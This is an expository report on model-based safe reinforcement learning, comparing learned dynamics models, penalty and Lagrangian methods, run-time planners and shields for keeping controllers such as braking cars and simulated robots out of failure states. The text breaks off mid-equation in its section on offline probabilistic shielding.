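# Model-based safe reinforcement learning: is a shield needed when the model is accurate?

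## What are a learned dynamics model, a safe policy and a shield?

Model-based safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training controllers that must avoid certain situations, such as a car hitting a wall. In reinforcement learning, the controller, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, its environment responds, and a number called the reward scores the result. A model-based agent also has a model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, so it can identify a dangerous action before taking it. A shield is a separate component that can use the same predictions to check each action at run time and override unsafe ones. Whether a system with an accurate model also needs a shield is an open question, and answering it requires a careful definition of "safe".

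### States, actions and models

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next. For a car approaching a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. It must include speed because a car that can easily stop within ten metres at walking pace cannot do so at motorway speed. The actions are degrees of throttle and braking, and the transition rule is ordinary mechanics.

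A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. Crash penalties are discounted in the same way, so the penalty for a distant crash can count for less than the immediate reward for driving fast.

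Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards the agent collects. Model-based methods use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts as model-based any approach to an MDP that uses a model, "known or learned", and also learns a policy or a value function (an estimate of the return to expect from each state). The model therefore need not come from data. For the car and the wall, a physics textbook would supply it. For a walking robot or a car on a wet road, at least part of the model usually has to be learned from data.

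Often the agent receives only camera images, not d and v. A world model then compresses the images into an internal description of the scene, called the latent state, and predicts how it changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the latent state may not match the physical state, and that a description good enough for predicting reward can lack a fact needed for choosing a safe action. They imagine a robot whose latent state no longer includes an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot may have too little time to stop.

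An agent can use a model to plan or to learn in imagination. In planning, it uses the model's predictions to compare candidate action sequences each time it has to act. In imagination-based learning, the model generates trajectories during training, and the policy learns from those. Wang and colleagues note that the finished policy may never use the model again, though it can keep any biases in the imagined experience. A policy trained with an excellent model can therefore still have no model to check its next action against.

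In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a reason to use models in safety work. Engineers often know in advance which states count as violations, but model-free algorithms typically cannot use this knowledge and must commit some violations before learning to avoid them. A model-free car, for example, would have to hit walls to learn to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

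### Failure, and the point of no return

The failure set is the set of states that count as violations. For the car, this is every state in which it reaches the wall while still moving. An engineer can specify this set without knowing anything about the brakes.

Avoiding the failure set one step at a time is not enough, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Let b be the car's maximum braking deceleration. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. If the car is 9 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not hit anything, but even with the brakes fully on it will reach the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 3 m/s. Thomas and colleagues call a state like this irrecoverable, meaning that it is not a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has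 not hit a pedestrian but can no longer avoid doing so. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies control engineering to generative AI, describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control in the same way, as present actions that break no constraint but still steer the system to where failure is unavoidable.

The largest safe set contains all the states that are neither failures nor irrecoverable. From each of them, some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, this is the region where d ≥ v²/(2b). The required distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 5 m/s needs 2.5 metres and one at 20 m/s needs 40.

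Control theorists call this region the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. "Controlled-invariant" means that from any state inside the set, some policy keeps the car inside it. Many smaller sets also have this property. One is the set of states in which the car is parked, but a car kept in that set can't go anywhere. The largest set is of interest because it excludes only the states from which no policy can keep the car safe.

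*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every possible next state still lies in the largest safe set. Suppose the car is 12 metres away at 10 m/s and makes a decision ten times a second. It can safely hold its speed for two steps, covering a metre in each. At 10 metres, full braking is the only safe action left. Holding speed for another tenth of a second is unsafe, even though the collision is still more than a second away.

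Judging whether an action is safe therefore requires knowledge of the dynamics as well as the failure set. This is why Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to list violations but not irrecoverable states, which have to be derived from the model.

It also has to look far enough ahead. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied a braking task of this kind, with stronger brakes (10 m/s²), a decision every 0.1 seconds, and a reward that penalised braking effort. They gave one controller the exact equations of motion and required only that no step within its planning window hit the obstacle. With a short window, it crashed from some starting points where braking earlier would have avoided the obstacle. Because braking reduced the reward, it didn't brake until the obstacle came into the window, which was too late to stop. The model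 was exact, so the short window caused all of these crashes. With a window of ten steps, the controller stayed safe from nearly every state in the largest safe set.

Other actors make the safe set smaller. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state dangerous if the environment could make failure unavoidable whatever the agent does. If the wall were a lorry that might reverse, 10 metres would no longer be enough at 10 m/s.

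### How safe is safe?

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost to the MDP, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. Under this expected-cost constraint, a policy that crashes once in every thousand approaches to the wall exactly meets a budget of 0.001 per approach.

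Under a hard constraint, failure must not occur on any trajectory. Oh and colleagues write this as a requirement that the state stay outside the failure set at every time step with probability 1. They object to the CMDP formulation because it can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs as long as the average is acceptable.

Yang and colleagues note that a limit of zero on summed costs is the same as requiring every single cost to be zero, but a training algorithm may not reach zero in practice. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares several constrained-learning algorithms on the braking car, where the right answer is known from the stopping formula. Three of them (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) produced policies that broke the stopping condition from at least one starting state. A fourth, CPO, respected it, but its cost was on average 39%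 away from the optimum. Even one bad starting state violates a hard constraint, and these failures occurred on a problem with only two state variables and a solution that fits on one line.

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, takes a middle position that caps the probability of any violation over the whole run at some small number and treats hard safety as the special case where that number is zero. The risk of a violation can grow quickly with the length of the run. At ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per decision adds up to about a 63% chance of at least one failure within 28 hours. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often state probabilistic guarantees over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

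A policy can meet an expected-cost budget and still sometimes violate a hard constraint, because the budget only limits cost on average. Meeting the budget therefore does not show that the policy is safe enough to go without a shield built to enforce that constraint.

### Shields

A shield sits outside the policy and checks the actions the policy proposes. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. Researchers in that field first built shields in the mid-2010s for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. Könighofer and colleagues date the first works on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. Alshiekh and colleagues wanted the shield to enforce the safety specification during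 and after training, and to forbid an action only if it could endanger safety.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For the braking car at 10 m/s, this list is long at 12 metres but has only one action at 10 metres. In post-shielding, the agent chooses any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

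The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding depends partly on convenience. Könighofer and colleagues explain that pre-shielding is simple when the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, but can be awkward otherwise. Post-shielding works with almost any learning algorithm, but a careless implementation interferes with learning. If the agent proposes full throttle, the shield brakes instead, and the agent then receives the reward for braking, it may learn to prefer full throttle. Crediting the reward to the action the car carried out avoids this problem.

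*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a post-shield for driving that is close to the running example. Several of the shield's rules measure the distance d to a hazard, compute the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2·a·d) for a braking rate a, and clip the driving command to that speed. With a = 5 m/s², the cap is 10 m/s at 10 metres and 5 m/s at 2.5 metres. This formula is the boundary of the largest safe set, solved for speed. Few real systems have a boundary with such a simple formula, so other shields precompute the safe set numerically or simulate a backup policy (the cautious controller that takes over when the shield rejects an action) at every step.

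Control engineers usually call a shield a "safety filter", as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) do in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*. Some authors distinguish between the terms. For Oh and colleagues, a shield works on a simplified version of the problem with finitely many states, while a safety filter works on the original, often continuous, problem. Others use the terms more loosely. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), for example, lists a method named "model predictive shielding" among its safety filters. Both terms describe a component outside the policy that can stop an unsafe action, and this report uses "shield" for both.

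### Why keep both?

A shield needs a model to identify which actions lead to irrecoverable states. If the model can predict this at run time, it could also have been used during training to simulate crashes, which could then be penalised to teach the policy to brake in time. Thomas and colleagues base their method on this premise. They write that where looking a short time ahead is enough to avoid danger, an agent with "a sufficiently accurate model can avoid unsafe states". Their method uses the reward to train the policy to be safe and adds no shield.

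A shield is unnecessary if the policy only ever proposes safe actions. Oh and colleagues define a perfect safety filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so adding one to such a policy would not change how the car drives. A more conservative shield, which also blocks some safe actions, would slow the car down without making it safer.

Oh and colleagues themselves recommend the opposite, training with the most permissive filter available and keeping it in place at deployment. But their policies learn without a model, so the recommendation does not directly apply to someone who has a good one.

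A shield can look superfluous when the model is right, but a wrong model does not obviously strengthen the case for one. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model, and that a shield cannot protect against a danger the model leaves out. The shield can therefore look misleading when the model is wrong. For example, if the policy and the shield both rely on a model that overstates how well the brakes work, both will brake too late.

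The step from an accurate model to a safe policy is a weak point in the argument. Accurate predictions don't ensure that the policy picks safe actions in every state it reaches. Wang and colleagues warn that the safety of a system built on a world model cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. The policy also depends on a reward, a finite amount of training and a neural network that only approximates what the training data contained. It may also be driving the car during training, before it is safe.

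## How do online methods learn a safe policy from a model?

An online method gathers its own data by acting in the environment while it learns. If the method also learns a model, the agent repeatedly acts, stores what happened, refits the model to the stored data, and improves the policy on trajectories that the model generates. These steps do not make the policy safe by themselves, so the method has to add safety through the reward, a limit on predicted cost, or a planner that rejects dangerous plans at run time.

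### The training loop

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), an algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, is a simple example of the loop. It starts by taking random actions to collect initial data for the model. After each episode, it refits its model, an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state and the reward. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The algorithm then picks states from its stored experience and runs the current policy in the model for ten steps from each, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.

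These imagined steps train a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The policy shifts towards actions with a high Q. Each training batch is 90% imagined data and 10% real data.

Suppose the car from the running example was once 12 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s. From that stored state, the model can simulate braking at once, braking half a second later and not braking at all. The policy can then learn from simulated crashes. Simulated experience is also plentiful. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) reports about 12 million simulated steps for every real episode.

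Imagined trajectories are usually short, because prediction errors build up when a model's outputs become its next inputs. The critic estimates the return beyond the last imagined step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this works in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from imagined latent states. For a 15-step rollout, the estimated return is r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ¹⁴r̂₁₄ + γ¹⁵V(z₁₅), where r̂ is a predicted reward, z₁₅ is the last imagined latent state and V is the critic's estimate of the return from that state. Dreamer averages such sums over different cut-off points. A danger 40 steps away can therefore influence the policy only through the critic, however good the model's short predictions are.

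### A penalty for failure

SMBPO discourages failure by changing the reward. In the modified problem, an agent that enters a failure state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. If C is too small, the best policy may be to collect high rewards for a while and then fail. Thomas and colleagues work out how large C has to be.

These methods assume that failure follows soon after it becomes unavoidable. There must be a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches the failure set within H* steps. In the car example, full braking delays the crash longest, and a car braking at b = 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s. At ten decisions a second, an irrecoverable car therefore hits the wall within 20 steps, so the assumption holds with H* = 20.

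Their lemma says that if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, then in every state each safe action has a higher optimal Q than each unsafe one. The optimal policy for the modified problem will therefore take a safe action whenever one exists.

The proof compares the worst safe behaviour with the best unsafe behaviour. A policy that stays safe forever earns at least r_min at every step, so its discounted return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). A policy that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max for H* steps and then −C forever, so its discounted return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ). The lemma's condition makes the second bound smaller than the first.

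With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound becomes 1/0.99^H* − 1. For H* = 10, C must exceed about 0.106. A reckless policy can earn at most 9.56 in ten steps. A penalty of 0.106 at every step after the crash is worth −10.6 at the moment of the crash and −9.56 when discounted to the start, so the policy gains nothing by being reckless. The car, with H* = 20, needs a penalty above 0.22. For H* = 100 the bound is 1.73, and for H* = 500 it is 151.

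The bound is modest only when a safety violation follows soon after it becomes unavoidable. A drone that has flown too far to return on its battery might stay in the air for another twenty minutes, which is 12,000 steps at ten decisions a second. The same formula would require a penalty of more than 10⁵², which is too large for any neural network to learn from. A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but the critic would have to estimate returns over a longer future.

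The step count in the proof is also one too low. The unsafe action itself takes a step, and if it leads to an irrecoverable state, the H* steps begin only after that. The exponent should therefore be H* + 1, which raises 0.106 to 0.117 and 1.73 to 1.76. The published bound is slightly too low, but this matters little in practice because C can be set higher.

The lemma supports the idea that a shield is redundant. It shows that a finite penalty can produce a policy that meets a hard constraint, even though training only maximises expected return. But it assumes the true dynamics, an exactly optimal policy, and a deterministic environment.

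The last requirement is hard to relax. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics but did not test it. They call an action p-safe if good behaviour afterwards can keep the chance of ever failing below p. Any other action is risky, and they assume that it leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. A p-safe action can also end in failure, so raising the penalty lowers its value too. For rewards between 0 and 1, their inequality for the penalty has a solution only if qγ^H is greater than p, so every risky action would need a probability of failure far above p. They also remark that q cannot exceed p, in which case no penalty satisfies the inequality.

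#### What if the model is uncertain?

For deterministic environments, Thomas and colleagues extend the lemma to an imperfect but calibrated model, one that outputs a set of possible next states T̂(s, a) which always contains the true one. An ordinary Q update adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Theirs assumes the worst next state in the set:

Q(s, a) ← r̃(s, a) + γ min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

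Here r̃ is the reward with the penalty included. They call this the "Bellmin" operator, after the Bellman operator it modifies. Repeating the update leads to a single pessimistic Q function. Because the set always includes the true next state, the pessimistic Q never exceeds the true one.

They prove that if at least one action in a state has a pessimistic Q of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic Q is safe. By the lemma, the true Q of every unsafe action is below this threshold, so its pessimistic Q is too. Any action that reaches the threshold is therefore safe and has a higher pessimistic Q than every unsafe action.

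On a wet road, the model might predict a range of speeds after each tenth of a second of braking. If the car would stop in time even at the top of that range, the theorem can apply. If the range is so wide that the car might hit the wall whatever the agent does, no action reaches the threshold and the theorem guarantees nothing. Thomas and colleagues expect this in states far from the data, but think it plausible that the theorem's condition holds in states the agent has already visited.

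Even there, the guarantee covers only one decision. A high immediate reward can push an action above the threshold even when no action in the next state reaches it. That next state is safe, but the theorem no longer provides a way to stay safe from there.

#### What the code does

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues ran differs from the one in the theorem. It averages over the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the minimum, as the theorem does, because they found the minimum too conservative and harmful to exploration. The ensemble is also unlikely to be calibrated, because a few predicted points in a continuous state space will almost never include the true next state exactly. H* is unknown in practice, so they tried rollout lengths of five and ten steps and chose ten. They estimated r_min and r_max from the data.

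Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO in the MuJoCo physics simulator on four robots that were standard at the time: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. A robot failed if it fell over or, in the half-cheetah's case, if its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not already include the safety goal.

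Over five runs per method, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safe methods, with far fewer safety violations. It also had fewer violations than MBPO, the same algorithm without the penalty. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

Two of the model-free methods had something close to a shield. Recovery RL hands control to a recovery policy when a learned critic predicts danger, and SQRL rejects actions that its critic rates as too risky. SMBPO, which trains a penalised policy with a model, therefore did better than guarded policies trained without one. This gives some support to the argument that a shield is redundant, but it doesn't isolate the shield's effect, because the methods also differed in whether they had a model. SMBPO also still had violations during training.

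### A price on predicted cost

The penalty method needs a list of failure states and a value for C before training starts. A Lagrange multiplier lets the algorithm adjust the penalty as it learns. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, d is the cost limit and λ is the weight on cost. After each update, λ changes to max(0, λ + μ(J_C − d)), where μ is the step size. If the limit is 25 and the model predicts a cost of 40, λ rises by 15μ. If the predicted cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can take more risk.

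This approach aims to keep expected cost within a limit rather than enforce a hard constraint. Its advantage is that the agent can learn from experience what counts as costly, even when its only observations are images.

LAMBDA, As and colleagues' agent, applies this idea inside a world model. To account for epistemic uncertainty, it samples five plausible versions of the model and simulates the policy in each. It uses the highest of the five cost estimates for the constraint and the highest return estimate for the objective. Combining pessimistic cost estimates with optimistic return estimates encourages the agent to explore without ignoring risk.

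Thomas and colleagues found pessimism harmful, but LAMBDA was safer and got more reward when it mixed optimism and pessimism than when it simply averaged over the five models. One likely reason for the difference is that the Bellmin operator is pessimistic about everything, including reward, which discourages the agent from trying anything new.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on SG6, six tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. The robot sees only first-person images of 64 × 64 pixels. LAMBDA's average return was 10.07, and its average cost was 16.3 per 1,000-step episode. That cost is below the limit of 25 but still far from avoiding hazards entirely. LAMBDA was the only one of four agents to meet the limit on all six tasks, and it needed one or two million real steps, while the others had ten million or more.

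*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) brought costs much closer to zero. It extends DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, with a predictor of immediate cost and a critic for long-term cost. One variant trains its policy in imagination with a Lagrange multiplier and uses no planner. On five image-based tasks, this variant got about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost, when both had a cost limit of 2.

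How much reward SafeDreamer lost depended on the task. In a car-racing game where each step with a skidding wheel added 1 to the cost, SafeDreamer had an average return of 763 and a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a return of 775 and a cost of 580. On a Formula One track with barriers, SafeDreamer reduced the cost from 56.4 to 0.43 and the return from 32.2 to 25.3. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, it reached its destination in all ten test drives, which used the same road as training, but its average cost was 2.2, counting 1 for each step in a collision or off the road.

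Huang and colleagues wanted a cost of zero but usually set the limit to 2, because the learned cost model can give a small positive value even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, this small error might make the planning variants reject every plan. The trained policy could sometimes work with that limit but needed more data.

Better models seemed to make the policy safer. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of training that teaches the world model to reconstruct images, the cost stopped falling. Using a larger latent state reduced the cost.

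#### Successors

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for agents whose camera doesn't show the full state of the environment. During training in a simulator, its critics and predictors also receive the true state, but the finished policy has to act without it. The paper reports a 136% improvement in performance for 28% more training time. It also uses a theorem to argue that agents trained without the true state underestimate risk. However, the theorem is about a quantity that the agent maximises, and the paper applies it to cost, which the agent tries to keep low. The inequality would be reversed for an agent that minimises cost, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

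*SafeDojo* (2026) extends training in imagination to robot policies that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, using a video model as the simulator. It learns its safety signal from data instead of relying on an engineer's list of failures.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tests most directly whether a policy that is safe in imagination is also safe in the real system. Its method, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents that share one cost limit. Shmueli and Shperberg show that the gap between imagined and real cost is exactly the sum of two errors, averaged over the states the real system visits. The first is the error in the predicted immediate cost, and the second is the error in future cost caused by mispredicting the next state.

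They therefore set the penalty weight from the cost measured in real episodes. For its trained policy, SafeDreamer uses imagined cost instead. If a model predicts only half of the true cost, a weight based on imagined cost stops rising while the real cost is still twice the limit, whereas one based on measured cost keeps rising until the team actually meets the limit.

In simulated StarCraft battles, where losing a unit counts as cost, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than two model-free methods in 23 of 24 combinations of task and limit. The stronger model-free method typically needed ten to twenty times as many real interactions to match CA-MAMBA. But no method met a limit of zero casualties, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 higher limits.

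Shmueli and Shperberg then looked for the cause on one task from each of their two benchmarks. When they fixed the penalty weight so that cost counted as much as reward, CA-MAMBA met a tight speed limit that it had missed with its learned weight, without losing reward. The model's cost estimates had been good enough, but the learned weight had risen too slowly. In the StarCraft task, a weight five times as high made the agents avoid combat altogether, so they won no battles. An adequate model therefore still produced an unsafe policy in one case and a useless one in the other because the penalty weight was badly set.

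### Planning at run time

SafeDreamer also has a variant that plans at run time. At every decision, it samples several hundred action sequences of 15 steps, predicts their rewards and costs, and keeps those that meet the cost limit. It picks the most rewarding of these, samples new sequences close to them, and repeats the process six times. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan.

A planner can react to the current situation, even if the policy never learned to handle it. In a task with moving obstacles, SafeDreamer's planner earned more reward than its trained policy. In a box-pushing task, the policy did better because it had learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which was hard for the planner to find in its limited search.

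Planning is also short-sighted. As and colleagues used LAMBDA's world model with a planner that rejected unsafe action sequences and had no critic. The planner did considerably worse than LAMBDA's trained policy. When the goal was out of view, the planner tended not to find it, while the trained policy turned around until the goal was visible.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect one did not ensure safety. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator, planned 15 steps ahead and compared 150 action sequences, without a critic. It struggled to stay safe in the task with moving obstacles. They attributed this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic, though the small number of sequences may also have contributed.

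*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) combines a planner with a trained policy. The system, SPOWL, trains a cautious policy with a Lagrange multiplier. It plans only three steps ahead and uses critics to estimate what follows. A fixed cost limit worked badly with such a short horizon. If the limit allows one violation in every three steps, a 200-step episode can contain about 70 violations. A very low limit kept the agent from exploring.

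SPOWL therefore takes its limits from the policy. It simulates the policy from the current state and averages the predicted return and cost. The planner keeps only action sequences that are at least as good on both measures, and falls back on the policy's own sequences if there are none. SPOWL then chooses the planned action over the policy's action only if the critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost. Over 60% of its actions came from the planner.

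Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 is the planning agent that SPOWL is built on, and it ignores cost. Each entry gives the average return and then the average cost per episode after five million real steps.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
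| Point robot, box pushing | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged Doggo, goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| Ant, goal | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL kept most of TD-MPC2's return on several tasks and reduced its cost by over 90% on all seven. SafeDreamer's zero costs are less impressive than they look, because its robots hardly moved and so rarely hit anything. The comparison also put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage, because all the agents received position and distance readings, while most of SafeDreamer's original tests used images. On the ant task, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and the ant's episodes can end sooner.

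SPOWL's own costs are low but not zero, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that it can violate constraints early in training.

### Is a planner already a shield?

A planner that rejects dangerous action sequences can prevent unsafe actions at run time, as a shield does. If such a planner counts as a shield, SafeDreamer's planning variant is not evidence that an agent with an accurate model can do without one.

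*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) distinguishes safety filters from planners by where the action comes from. A safety filter takes an action proposed by another controller and changes it as little as possible, while the paper's planner searches for a safe action directly from camera images. Wang and colleagues make a similar division in their survey, classing SafeDreamer as a defence in planning and shielding as a defence in action control.

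The distinction is harder to draw in a running system. SafeDreamer's planner can consider action sequences from a policy trained only for reward. If it rejects one because of its predicted cost and chooses another, it overrides that policy's proposal, much as a post-shield would.

A shield and an online planner differ more in what they do when no option looks safe. A shield switches to a backup policy, ideally one shown to be safe from the current state. If too few action sequences meet the cost limit, SafeDreamer's planner favours those with the lowest predicted cost, even if that cost is high. SPOWL returns to its trained policy, which has no safety guarantee either.

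SPOWL's last check also differs from a shield's. Suppose the policy's action is to hold speed and the planner's is to brake. If the critics predict that braking is safer but earns less reward, SPOWL holds speed, because a planned action has to be at least as good as the policy's on both safety and reward. A shield would brake if holding speed were unsafe. SPOWL's planner is meant to improve on a cautious policy, and safety depends mostly on that policy. The cost check in SafeDreamer's basic planner is closer to a shield, because it keeps the search for reward from choosing dangerous actions.

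SMBPO, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer's trained policy are cleaner tests of the redundancy argument because none of the three predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. Any safety they have must already be in the policy. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer still use part of the world model after training to turn images into a latent state.

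## How do methods trained on a fixed dataset use a model to stay safe?

An offline method learns from a fixed dataset, such as logs of human driving, and does not act in the environment during training, so a self-driving car can't hit a wall while it learns. But the model never gets new data to correct its mistakes, and the final policy may depend on those mistakes.

An online agent often discovers a mistake by acting on it. Suppose every driver in a fixed dataset began to brake at least 20 metres from a wall. The model has no data on later braking, so it might predict that a car at 10 m/s can stop within 7 metres when it really needs 10. A policy trained in this model will learn to brake 7 metres from the wall, because that lets it drive fast for longer. If the agent were learning online, its first real attempt would end in a crash and add the true braking distance to the data. Offline training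 collects no new data, so the error stays in the policy until someone uses the policy in a car.

These errors do more harm than their average size suggests, because training searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes. If 100 action sequences are equally good in reality, and a model predicts each one's remaining gap to the wall with an independent, normally distributed error (mean zero, standard deviation 1 metre), the sequence that looks best will have a predicted gap that is, on average, about 2.5 metres too large. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers seek out inputs where the model has "hallucinated" high returns or complete safety. Offline methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

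### A penalty on uncertainty

The standard remedy lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. They then trained a policy on imagined trajectories as usual. The policy can still leave the familiar part of the data, but only if the predicted gain is worth the penalty.

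The gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return equals γ times the error in the value of the next state, summed with discounting over the states the policy visits in the model. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). Each step therefore contributes at most λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If u is never smaller than that distance, the penalised return in the model can't exceed the true return, so training raises a lower bound on real performance.

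The learned policy's true return is therefore at least J(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π, where J(π) is the true return of π and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along its path through the model. The factor of two appears because the model may underestimate π's return by λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The drivers who supplied the data stayed where the model is accurate, so the learned policy should do about as well as they did or better. If the model is exact and u = 0, the learned policy is optimal.

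The theoretical penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ by hand. For u, they trained an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, and took the largest predicted standard deviation. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement within the ensemble as the typical measure, since networks trained on the same data tend to diverge where data are scarce. But if all the networks wrongly predict that the car stops in 7 metres, a penalty based on disagreement is close to zero.

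MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robots, and had the best score of six methods on 6 of the 12. The penalty mattered most when the policy had to do something new. In one test, the policy had to make a four-legged robot run at a 30-degree angle after training on data of it running straight ahead. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best trajectory in the data.

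These tests measured return, not safety. The penalty discourages uncertainty rather than danger, so a crash that appears many times in the data incurs little penalty, while a safe manoeuvre that no driver tried may incur a large one. Adding a crash penalty to the reward would extend the bound to safety, but only on average.

Several later methods apply the same caution differently:

- MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, ends an imagined trajectory when uncertainty passes a threshold.
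- RAMBO, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, trains the model against the policy. Among the dynamics that remain plausible given the data, it favours those in which the policy does worst, so it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty.
- *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) keeps reward and cost separate. For unfamiliar actions it lowers the estimated reward and raises the estimated cost.
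- *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

Of these approaches, raising the predicted cost addresses safety most directly, because a cost limit applies however high the reward is, while a high enough reward can outweigh a reward penalty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost, though its method is online.

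### A shield inside training

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the dataset to compute a shield that forbids doubtful actions, and restrict training to the actions it permits. The method works for problems with a finite number of states. An engineer has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, but not the transitions' probabilities.

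The first step is to build an interval model. For each action in each state, the method counts how often each next state followed, and gives every transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Hoeffding's inequality sets the margin on either side of the estimate:

η = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability.

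The second step computes, for every state and action, the worst-case probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. Let V be 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else,

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) = min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′),

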